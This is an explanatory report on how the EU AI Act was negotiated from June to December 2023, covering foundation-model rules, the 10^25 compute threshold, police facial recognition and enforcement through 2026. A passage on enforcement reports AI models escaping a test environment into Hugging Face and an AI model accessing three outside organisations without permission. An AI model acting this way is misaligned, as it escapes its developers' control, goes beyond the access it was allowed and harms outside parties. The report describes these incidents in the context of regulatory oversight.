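# The European Parliament's June 2023 position on the AI Act and the negotiations to December 2023

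## Who negotiated for Parliament, and what did it vote for on 14 June 2023?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, allows others on conditions (in hiring or policing, for example), and leaves most alone. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. Parliament's negotiators then worked on a common text with the governments of the member states, and they reached a political agreement late on 8 December 2023. Two of the hardest disputes were over police use of live facial recognition and over foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be used to build many applications. The models behind ChatGPT are an example.

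### How the EU makes a law

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the Union's executive, drafts a bill. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, can each amend it, and it becomes law only if both adopt the same text. Madiega (2021), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the two as being "on equal footing". They usually find the common text in trilogues, which are informal, closed meetings between small teams from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament and the Council must still vote on any text the teams agree on.

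The negotiators worked from a table with one provision per row. Its columns gave the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's wording, followed by the draft agreement. One version appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish government sent to the other member states on 24 November 2023. Green rows needed only confirmation, yellow rows needed final checks, and red rows were left for the politicians. Spain wrote the note because it held the Council presidency, a six-month chairmanship that includes negotiating for all the member states. Before each round, it had to ask their ambassadors what it could concede.

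Before Parliament voted, the Commission and the Council had each produced a text. The Commission's proposal sorted AI into four levels of risk, from uses it would ban, such as social scoring by governments, to uses it would leave free of new duties. The Council unanimously adopted its own version, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the Council narrowed the definition of AI, excluded national security, defence and military uses, and added a filter so that fewer systems would count as high-risk. It also wanted to let police use biometric identification in public places in exceptional cases, and it left some of the requirements for general-purpose AI to later implementing acts, according to EPRS's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023). ChatGPT had been public for six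 days when the Council adopted its text, and Parliament had six more months to consider it before voting.

### The negotiators

Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache drafted Parliament's position and led its negotiating team. Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), represented the internal market committee, and Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe, represented the civil liberties committee. Parliament had put the two committees jointly in charge of the bill, and they appointed the two men co-rapporteurs on 1 December 2021. The committees' report (European Parliament, 2023, A9-0188/2023) is 665 pages long and includes opinions from five other committees. Eva Maydell wrote the opinion for industry, research and energy, Axel Voss wrote the one for legal affairs, and Marcel Kolaja wrote the one for culture and education.

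Each political group also had shadow rapporteurs, members who follow a bill and negotiate on it for their group. Voss was also a shadow rapporteur, alongside Deirdre Clune, for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

From July 2023, Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, led the negotiations for the Council. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, represented the Commission. His colleague Margrethe Vestager told Parliament that the Commission would act as an "honest broker" between Parliament and the Council, although the Commission's own proposal on live facial recognition was much closer to the governments' position.

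### The committee vote of 11 May

Members had proposed about 3,300 amendments, according to Vestager. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, reported that the co-rapporteurs began with the least controversial parts, hoping to build momentum, and turned to biometric recognition later. Kim van Sparrentak, a shadow rapporteur for the Greens, said the work took a year and a half and hundreds of hours of negotiations.

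What they produced was a package that most groups could support, with one hole in it. The EPP did not accept a complete ban on live biometric identification, and before the committee vote Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that members would vote on that point separately because it was "not part of the compromise". The EPP lost there. The committees then adopted the report as a whole by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. (The EPRS note gives 84 in favour, but the roll call has 83 names.) Counting those names by group gives this split:

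| Group | Shadow rapporteurs | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | Deirdre Clune, Axel Voss | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | Petar Vitanov | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | Svenja Hahn | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Rob Rooken, Kosma Złotowski | 3 | 1 | 1 |
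| Identity and Democracy (far right) | Jean-Lin Lacapelle, Jaak Madison | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The Left | Cornelia Ernst, Kateřina Konečná | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-attached | none | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The seven members who voted against had opposing reasons. Both of The Left's shadow rapporteurs thought the text too weak. Konečná objected that AI used to screen job applicants or decide dismissals would no longer automatically count as high-risk, and Ernst wanted facial recognition banned on recorded as well as live footage. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak conservative, complained in a written statement that Britain was regulating AI at a tenth of the cost.

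### The argument over police cameras

The EPP tabled amendments in the full Parliament, trying again to restore the exceptions in the Commission's proposal. These amendments took up much of the debate on 13 June, which the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023) records speech by speech.

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, argued for an exception to find missing children. He said that 76 percent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours, so police need every tool immediately. Andreas Schwab, a German colleague who had abstained in committee, pointed to countries with long experience of terrorism and said the group was asking for only two exceptions, missing children and terrorism. But Geoffroy Didier, from France, listed a third, arresting people for offences that carry at least three years in prison. That category is much larger, which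 matters because the opponents worried mainly about how far an exception would extend.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens, put that worry most sharply. He said that courts have thousands of people on wanted lists at any moment, so the supposed exceptions were eyewash. If that is right, an exception for wanted suspects would in effect be a permanent permission. Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative who said he usually votes against EU laws, agreed that exceptions open doors. Petar Vitanov, for the S&D, doubted that the technology would catch the right people anyway. He told a story about a Pentagon test in which eight soldiers got past an AI detection system, some by somersaulting, some by hiding under cardboard boxes and one by dressing up as a tree. He concluded that those who want to hide will manage it and the innocent will suffer.

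Neither side offered much evidence. Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters when a child disappears, which nobody disputed, but not that face-scanning cameras find children faster. Breyer claimed, without citing a source, that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist and that up to 99 percent of its alarms were false.

Members also argued over whether the EPP had acted in good faith. Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether he thought it right to stab his own group's rapporteur in the back, and Clare Daly of The Left accused the EPP of going back on what it had agreed in committee. Schwab answered that his group had asked for separate votes from the start, which seems to be correct, given what Agence Europe reported before 11 May. Another EPP member, Javier Zarzalejos, was tired of hearing about China whenever someone raised a security concern, and said he was talking about European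 states under the rule of law.

Benifei closed by reminding members that the committee text still let the police search recordings after a serious crime, with a judge's permission. This only partly answered Lenaers's point, which was about the first three hours.

Foundation models caused far less trouble in Parliament. Tudorache admitted that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm", and said the rules for it had overwhelming support in all groups. Voss criticised the bill in general, calling it still too unbalanced, with too many proposals driven by fear and too little help for small companies. The resistance on foundation models came from national governments in the autumn.

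### What Parliament adopted

Members voted on 14 June. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 separate votes before the final one, ten of them on Article 5, which contains the bans. Every EPP amendment to restore the police exceptions failed, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Parliament adopted the committee text unchanged, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The final vote was 499 in favour and 28 against, with 93 abstentions.

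Benifei said afterwards that the EPP's attempt had "totally failed" and that a very large majority of the group had still supported the report. But the mandate was a little softer than the vote count implied, because the EPP's speakers had just put on record that they would accept more or less what the Commission had proposed. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian from Tudorache's own group, had done the same, writing that he opposed a complete ban and wanted live facial recognition allowed with a court's permission for especially serious crimes. Any government that wanted exceptions could guess from these statements that Parliament would not let the whole law fail over them.

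The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the vote, sets out what members had changed in the Commission's text. The main points were these:

- They rewrote the definition of an AI system to match the one used by the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies. The Commission had relied on a list of programming techniques that it could update; the version that the European Parliament (2024) later printed in the Official Journal refers instead to abilities such as learning, reasoning or modelling.
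- They banned live biometric identification in public places outright, and added bans on predictive policing, on sorting people by sensitive traits, on emotion recognition in four settings, including workplaces and schools, and on scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build databases.
- They wrote duties for the providers of foundation models into a new Article 28b, and required generative systems to disclose that their output came from AI and to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.
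- They classed systems meant to influence voters or the result of an election as high-risk, along with the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms.
- They required anyone putting a high-risk system to use to assess its effect on fundamental rights first.
- They set fines of up to 7 percent of a company's annual turnover.

Members also wanted an independent AI Office in Brussels, and a right for people to complain to a national authority and to get an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. They loosened the Commission's text in two places. A system in one of the listed areas would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, a condition Konečná had objected to, and research and most open-source components would fall outside the rules.

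### Five rounds

Parliament's first reading remained open after the vote. Tudorache immediately asked to send the file back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions, as Parliament's rules allow, and added, "In fact, we start tonight." The European Parliament's *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), the transcript of the vote, shows that members agreed.

They did start that night, with Sweden in the chair for the Council, since its presidency ran until the end of June (Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) therefore counts 18 July as the first round under Spain). CDT Europe called the June meeting a "handshake". The Spanish note of 24 November gives the dates and results of the first four rounds:

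| Round | Date in 2023 | Presidency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 June | Sweden | Each side set out its priorities; officials got a broad mandate to work on the whole text |
| 2 | 18 July | Spain | Agreement on some of the easier parts and on most of the chapter on supporting innovation |
| 3 | 2–3 October, Strasbourg | Spain | More of the easier parts; no agreement on how to classify systems as high-risk, on the list of high-risk uses or on the law's scope |
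| 4 | 24 October, Brussels | Spain | Agreement on the mechanism for high-risk classification; none on foundation models, governance, the bans or police exceptions |
| 5 | 6–8 December, Brussels | Spain | Political agreement |

The negotiators dealt with the easier issues first, much as the co-rapporteurs had done inside Parliament, which left a very full agenda for the last meeting. Officials met six more times between the fourth round and 24 November, but twelve topics still remained for the politicians, including foundation models, the bans, the police exceptions and the fines. Time was short because the co-rapporteurs wanted a deal before the parliamentary term ended in 2024.

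Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement* reported that the ambassadors approved Spain's final mandate on 1 December, though some governments doubted that Spain could reach an agreement that week. The fifth round was due to start at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. It ended late on Friday 8 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Agreed* (2023).

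## Why did France, Germany and Italy oppose rules for foundation models, and how was the dispute settled?

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy refused to support binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act. They wanted codes of conduct instead, with no fines at first. They argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, not in the model itself, and they also had young AI companies at home to protect. They lost on the main point, since the December settlement imposed legal duties on all providers of foundation models and additional duties on providers of the most powerful ones.

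### Parliament's Article 28b

The Commission's 2021 proposal hardly touched foundation models. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes how the governments then changed their position more than once. Under Slovenia's presidency in 2021, the Council left general-purpose AI out. France held the presidency in the first half of 2022 and added duties for general-purpose AI, but only where it might be put to high-risk uses. The Council's position of December 2022 kept that condition, so a provider could avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

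Parliament's Article 28b (Amendment 399) applied to the model itself, whatever anyone later did with it. Before putting a foundation model on the market, the provider would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- use only datasets that it had checked for suitable sources and for bias;
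- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety, cybersecurity and "corrigibility" (how readily people can correct the model), and have independent experts help evaluate it;
- follow technical standards for saving energy and reducing waste, once these existed, and make the model's energy use measurable;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
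- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Besides the disclosure and copyright duties, providers of generative AI had to build in safeguards against illegal content.

The text the European Parliament adopted expressly covered foundation models released under open-source licences, although it exempted most other open-source components. It also had no size threshold, so a start-up's first model would have faced the same obligations as GPT-4.

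### A compromise that lasted two weeks

The Commission proposed a compromise at the trilogue of 2–3 October. According to the French outlet Contexte, quoted in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), Commission officials suggested that all foundation models follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and that those with significant impact also face evaluations or outside audits. Nobody had decided what would count as significant impact, though one source said that size could be a criterion.

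Spain worked this into a paper for the next round. By then the proposal had three tiers, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies. Every model would have transparency duties, "very capable" models would have more, and a third tier would cover general-purpose systems used at scale. Google (2023) wanted the third tier removed. It also called computing power and user numbers unsuitable as thresholds, and proposed limiting the rules to high-risk applications, with a code of practice for the most advanced models. The three governments made a very similar proposal a month later.

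After the round of 24 October, there seemed to be agreement on the tiered approach. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, point out that Parliament had made a significant concession by dropping its demand for the same rules for all providers. On 5 November Spain presented a draft that would require all providers to document their models' capabilities and limits and show that they respected copyright. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. A further Spanish proposal, described in Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), gave the Commission sole power to investigate and punish breaches.

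That left the question of which models were "high-impact". Spain wanted the Commission to decide within 18 months of the law taking effect. Parliament thought the choice too important to delegate, and on 8 November the co-rapporteurs circulated their own initial criteria.

At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, spoke against any rules for foundation models. Talks with Parliament broke down the next day, 10 November. Its representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

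### The case for self-regulation

On 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal position document, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Its central claim is that the law is about how people apply AI, "not the technology as such". A language model can draft a poem or screen job applicants, and the law already had rules for screening applicants. On this view the risk comes from how a model is used, so the duties should apply to the use. The governments also objected to "un-tested norms" for a technology that was changing quickly, and said that European companies needed room to innovate in order to compete.

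The three governments still proposed requiring each developer to publish a model card, a data sheet describing how the model works, its capabilities and its limits. Their examples of what a card could cover were the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers would follow codes of conduct based on principles that the G7 countries were drawing up. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to this body, and it would make suspected violations public.

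Under the proposal from France, Germany and Italy, governments could set up sanctions such as fines only after an observation period and a study of what had gone wrong, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting themselves. The three countries also rejected a two-tier system.

Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, gave an economic reason for regulating applications rather than technology. He said Europe had to do this "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023).

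Two companies hoped to compete with the leading developers of foundation models. Aleph Alpha had just received a funding commitment of $500 million, and Mistral, a French start-up founded that spring, was building models to rival OpenAI's. Cédric O, the French government's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, was now lobbying for Mistral. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies.

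The two companies opposed tiers even though the stricter tier would have applied mainly to American firms and left smaller rivals like them with light duties. Both were raising money to catch up with the American firms, and catching up would have put them in the stricter tier too. They presumably did not want to face its heavier rules.

Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, treats the non-paper as the product of a much larger lobbying campaign, and cites a figure of more than €97 million a year for technology companies' spending on EU lobbying. That figure is from 2021 and covers lobbying on all issues, so it is weak evidence about this dispute. The evidence for the influence of Mistral and Aleph Alpha is stronger, though it rests mostly on timing and shared arguments.

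### The replies

An unnamed Parliament official told the news site Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war" (*France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*, 2023). Benifei had been milder a few days earlier, saying that one way out might be to leave the matter to a future AI body and to implementing acts, but that delegating was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

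Bareis attacked the phrase "mandatory self-regulation", asking how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. This is a fair question about the fines, but Bareis overstates the point by saying there would be no external check at all, since the non-paper provided for a body that could inspect model cards. Bareis's stronger objection is that if the developer has no duties, the cost of compliance and the liability pass to the thousands of small companies and public agencies that build on the model, which know far less than the developer about how it was made.

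The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized digital firms, also called for requirements on foundation models, while DigitalEurope, whose members include large model developers, opposed the two tiers. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reported both positions. It also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, who said that an exemption "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public".

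The Stanford researchers noticed that Parliament, Spain and the three governments all accepted some transparency, so they drafted a basic tier of registration and a public report, and estimated what each disclosure in the report would cost a developer. They rated thirteen of the sixteen disclosures as "minimal cost", mostly because they covered things any developer already knows, such as the model's size and the computing power it took. The other three, on data sources, the summary of the data, and risks and how to reduce them, would have "some cost". The researchers challenged companies that complained about the burden to say which items were expensive.

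That was a good challenge, but the estimate leaves out legal fees, which may be a start-up's main expense. The researchers also said that they could not estimate the cost of the upper tier with any confidence, and only expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model.

The critics of tiers had a stronger argument about measurement. DigitalEurope (2023) said that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". The Stanford researchers suggested counting customers, downstream applications or users, but they gave no numerical threshold and proposed letting the future AI Office choose one.

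### How the negotiators settled it

The Commission produced a compromise text on 19 November, a day after the non-paper. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and adopted the model cards and codes that the governments had proposed. But it kept the two tiers, with extra duties for models that posed a "systemic risk", measured at first by computing power. It did not mention sanctions.

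Parliament's team would accept a code of conduct as long as it was accompanied by binding duties. At a technical meeting on 27 November, the team asked that every provider supply basic technical information and that models with systemic risk also be subject to rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and environmental impact. Spain replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day, a group of AI experts warned the German government that leaving foundation models out would be "a historic failure".

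The ambassadors revised Spain's mandate on 1 December, and the negotiators settled the issue in the first sitting of the last round, on 6–7 December. Spain circulated the compromise text on 7 December. Kutterer, who analysed a leaked copy, finds that it combines Parliament's substance with the Council's structure. According to Kutterer, it also borrows a model from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which likewise sets basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for the largest.

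| | Article 28b | Non-paper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All, with the same duties | All, with no tiers | All, with more duties for those with systemic risk |
| Documentation | Yes, kept for ten years | Model cards | Yes, for authorities and for companies building on the model |
| Risk assessment and evaluation | All models, with independent experts | Information in the model card | Systemic-risk models only |
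| Energy | Reduce and measure it | Not mentioned | Report it in the documentation |
| Training data | Check for bias; summarise copyrighted material | Publish results of bias studies | Summarise all training content; have a copyright policy |
| Safeguards against illegal output | Generative models | Security against abuse, through codes | No separate duty |
| Open-source models | Fully covered | No special rule | Excused from most documentation, unless they pose systemic risk |
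| Codes | Not central | The main instrument | One way to show compliance |
| Fines | Part of the law | Only after repeated breaches | Part of the law, from a fixed date |

Parliament kept the principle that the law should regulate foundation models themselves as well as their uses. It gave up most of the duties it had proposed for ordinary models, including those on bias and quality management. It got slightly more than it had asked for on training data, because the required summary now covers everything a provider used, not only copyrighted works. France, Germany and Italy got the codes and the light documentation for smaller developers that they wanted, but not the voluntary system these were meant to support.

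### What 10^25 operations means

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). According to Kutterer, the negotiators had discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The highest is 100,000 times the lowest, which suggests how little anyone knew about the amount of computation at which a model becomes dangerous.

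The figure is the total number of operations used in training, not a speed. Some reports confused the two because FLOP stands for one operation and FLOPS for operations per second. A footnote in Kutterer's paper also explains the term as a measure of processing speed. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 116 days to reach 10^25.

A common rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

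training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Two models trained on 15 trillion tokens each then come out on different sides of the line:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold.
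- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, above it.

With that much text, a model crosses the line at about 111 billion parameters.

The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. A count of users, which the Stanford researchers preferred, would identify a model only after it was widely used. But computing power is only a rough indicator of danger. Smaller models trained on more and better data can already outperform larger ones, so Kutterer expects the threshold to become less useful over time. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its performance in tests or its number of business users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

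The definitions behind the number are less satisfactory. Models have "high-impact capabilities" if they match the most advanced models, and systemic risks are the risks specific to those capabilities. Kutterer calls this tautological and asks why a known risk from smaller models should not count if it becomes widespread. The negotiators never really answered DigitalEurope's complaint about measurement; they picked a number they could change later.

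### From the Code of Practice to enforcement

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission had released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July, as IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* notes. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance in another way. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed, but Meta refused.

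Guidelines of 18 July set a much lower threshold for a model to count as general-purpose. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the criteria are more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language. Both models in the example above are well over the threshold.

For the first year the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, could not fine anyone. This was close to the observation period that the three governments had wanted, except that it had an end date and the duties were already law. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones hesitated to share information, even the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). One official's remark is weak evidence, but it gives some reason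 to doubt that the largest developers were eager to regulate themselves.

Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, testing models, ordering changes and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if the model's provider breaks the rules, which gives small firms some of the leverage they lacked in 2023. The Office is small for the job, with 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

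In July OpenAI had already confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the Office to be more active (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

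*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that received requests. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. It wants to know, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

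Some lawyers say that the incidents fall outside the AI Act and the Office has no power over them, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The incidents also count against the November 2023 argument that the risks lie in the application, because in both cases the damage occurred while the developer was still testing, before any customer had chosen a use.

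## How did a ban on biometric identification become a ban with exceptions?

After the negotiators settled the rules on foundation models on 7 December, the hardest subject left was police use of AI. Parliament had voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, and nearly all the governments wanted exceptions. They got three, for finding victims, stopping imminent threats and catching suspects of listed crimes. Parliament got tighter conditions on each use, and bans on several other kinds of biometric surveillance. It had less success with its limits on searching recorded footage, which were weakened further after the deal.

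### Live cameras and recordings

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces, or other bodily traits, with a database. The user doesn't know beforehand who will turn up. A passport gate is different because it only checks a traveller against one document. In live use, capture, comparison and matching happen without significant delay. For example, a camera in a station checks everyone who walks past against a watchlist and alerts officers. "Post" identification uses recordings. Detectives might search a police database for an unknown face from last week's footage, or search the footage for a known suspect.

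The Commission considered live use more dangerous than recorded use. It scans large numbers of people to find a few, it may discourage people from joining demonstrations, and officers act on a match at once, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. The Commission therefore proposed to ban live use by the police, with exceptions, and to class recorded use as high-risk, which would allow it subject to certain duties. The distinction makes less sense for surveillance than for mistakes, since a few weeks of recordings from enough cameras can show where somebody has been and which protests they attended.

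Benifei objected to the limits of the Commission's ban at a meeting with campaigners while Parliament was still working out its position. According to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, he called recorded footage and private spaces two loopholes and promised to do his best to close them.

The article that the European Parliament adopted forbade "the use of 'real-time' remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces". This ban had no exceptions and did not mention the police, so it would also have covered a shopping centre's cameras. Police could analyse recordings only with a court's prior authorisation, and only where "strictly necessary for the targeted search connected to a specific serious criminal offense".

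The Council's final offer is public because the German news site netzpolitik printed it. Henning, in *The Member States’ Wish List*, reproduces the text that the governments put to Parliament's team during the December session. Next to the other versions, it looks like this:

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's offer, December 2023 | Agreement, 8 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
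| Live identification | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone | Ban for police, with three exceptions and a shorter list of crimes | Ban for police, with three exceptions, a list of crimes and limits of time and place |
| Recorded footage | High-risk | Ban, except for police with a court's authorisation after a serious crime | High-risk, with a duty to notify authorities | Only for a targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime |
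| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people | Ban on sorting by sensitive traits | Ban, unless the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Ban on sorting by sensitive traits |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border authorities; elsewhere a duty to inform people | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban in work and education, with a safety exception |
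| Predictive policing | High-risk | Ban on predictions from profiling, location or past behaviour | Ban on opening an investigation solely because of a prediction | Ban on some predictions about individuals |
| Scraping of facial images | No rule | Ban | Ban | Ban |

### Terrorists, missing people and false alarms

The governments had demanded more in 2022, when, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the Council wanted to let authorities use live identification on anyone who refused or was unable to identify themselves during a check. The Council also excluded prisons and border areas from the definition of a public space. The December offer no longer included the identity-check exception.

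Minutes of the ambassadors' meetings, reported by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, show that in late November 2023 France, Italy, Hungary and four other governments wanted a longer list of crimes. Greece wanted prisons and border zones excluded from any ban. Spain, which negotiated for the Council, had an interest of its own because it already used predictive policing, which its ambassador called an important tool.

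France based its argument mainly on terrorism. In a paper of 24 November, France said it was "very important to preserve the possibility of searching for a person" who displays a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge, if that person is involved in violent extremism. The badge is an odd example because it isn't a bodily trait, and software that looks for badges hardly needs to infer anyone's religion from their face.

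Svenja Hahn, the liberal shadow rapporteur, said at the campaigners' meeting that Germany was the only government really against biometric identification, because its coalition agreement ruled the technology out. Germany was allied with France on foundation models, but not on this issue.

The governments also had some academic support. In *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023) called Parliament's approach to policing flawed. They wrote that the rules would affect both how police benefit from AI and how police deal with criminals who misuse it.

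One of the opponents' two arguments concerned error. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, one of them is a wanted person, and the software wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one true one, so about 99 percent of its alarms will be false. Breyer's unsourced figure from June was therefore plausible even for a fairly accurate system. Police can reduce the number of false alarms with a shorter watchlist or a stricter threshold for a match, though a stricter threshold also misses more of the people they want. Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others, and so may the surveillance itself. The *Civil society statement* from the European Digital Rights network (EDRi) and its allies warned that police AI disproportionately targets communities that are already marginalised.

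The other argument was about mass surveillance, which better software would not prevent. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, said at the campaigners' meeting that such systems would be unacceptable even if they made no errors. That objection also applies to a narrow exception, because even when a judge has approved a search for one person, the cameras must scan everybody to find them.

### The split in Parliament's team

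Parliament's negotiators had accepted exceptions five weeks before the negotiations ended. On 3 November the offices of Tudorache and Benifei circulated a text that allowed live identification of people suspected of serious crimes, with a threshold of five years in prison. ID Tech's *Compromise AI Act Would Drop Biometric Ban* (2023) reports that they asked in return for bans on scraping faces, on inferring sensitive traits, and on emotion recognition at work and in education. Police would also have to register their systems and assess the effect on fundamental rights first.

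This offer was part of a package, and Parliament could still withdraw it. Just before the last round, when the argument was already about the terms of the exceptions, Benifei told Eunews (2023) that any concessions to the Council needed independent supervision "so that the state does not control itself".

An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the talks on the bans began only at six in the morning, after a whole night on other subjects. The governments wanted Parliament to accept a package offer that was "extremely close to the Council position", according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023). Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the document "an absolute disgrace".

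The two co-rapporteurs disagreed about the Council's demands. Henning, citing Euractiv, writes that Tudorache seems to have supported them, at least for a time, and that Benifei opposed them. Iratxe García Pérez, who led Benifei's group, reportedly sided with Tudorache. Her party governed Spain and wanted the Spanish Council presidency to end with a success.

According to the Euractiv newsletter reproduced in apDC's *AI Act, Product Liability Directive, Platform Workers' Rulebook reach political agreement* (2024), it became clear that the Spanish proposal would not have a majority in Parliament, and officials called a recess after 22 hours. Parliament's team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions. The account of who supported what comes from a single outlet with unnamed sources, so it deserves some caution.

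On Friday 8 December, Parliament and the Council spent the day in separate rooms studying each other's proposals, with technical meetings in between. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the Council might give way on the bans, but as little as possible on those affecting security. The outcome roughly matched that report. Parliament got its ban on sorting people by sensitive traits without the Council's exception for crimes, but police and border guards could still use emotion recognition.

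### Three purposes and the conditions on them

Parliament's announcement of the deal gives three purposes for which police may use live identification:

- to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of a listed crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery.

The list of crimes got shorter at each step. The Commission had referred to the 32 categories of offence in the EU's arrest warrant law, provided they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Council's offer listed 19 and raised the threshold to four years. The final law lists 16, dropping computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.

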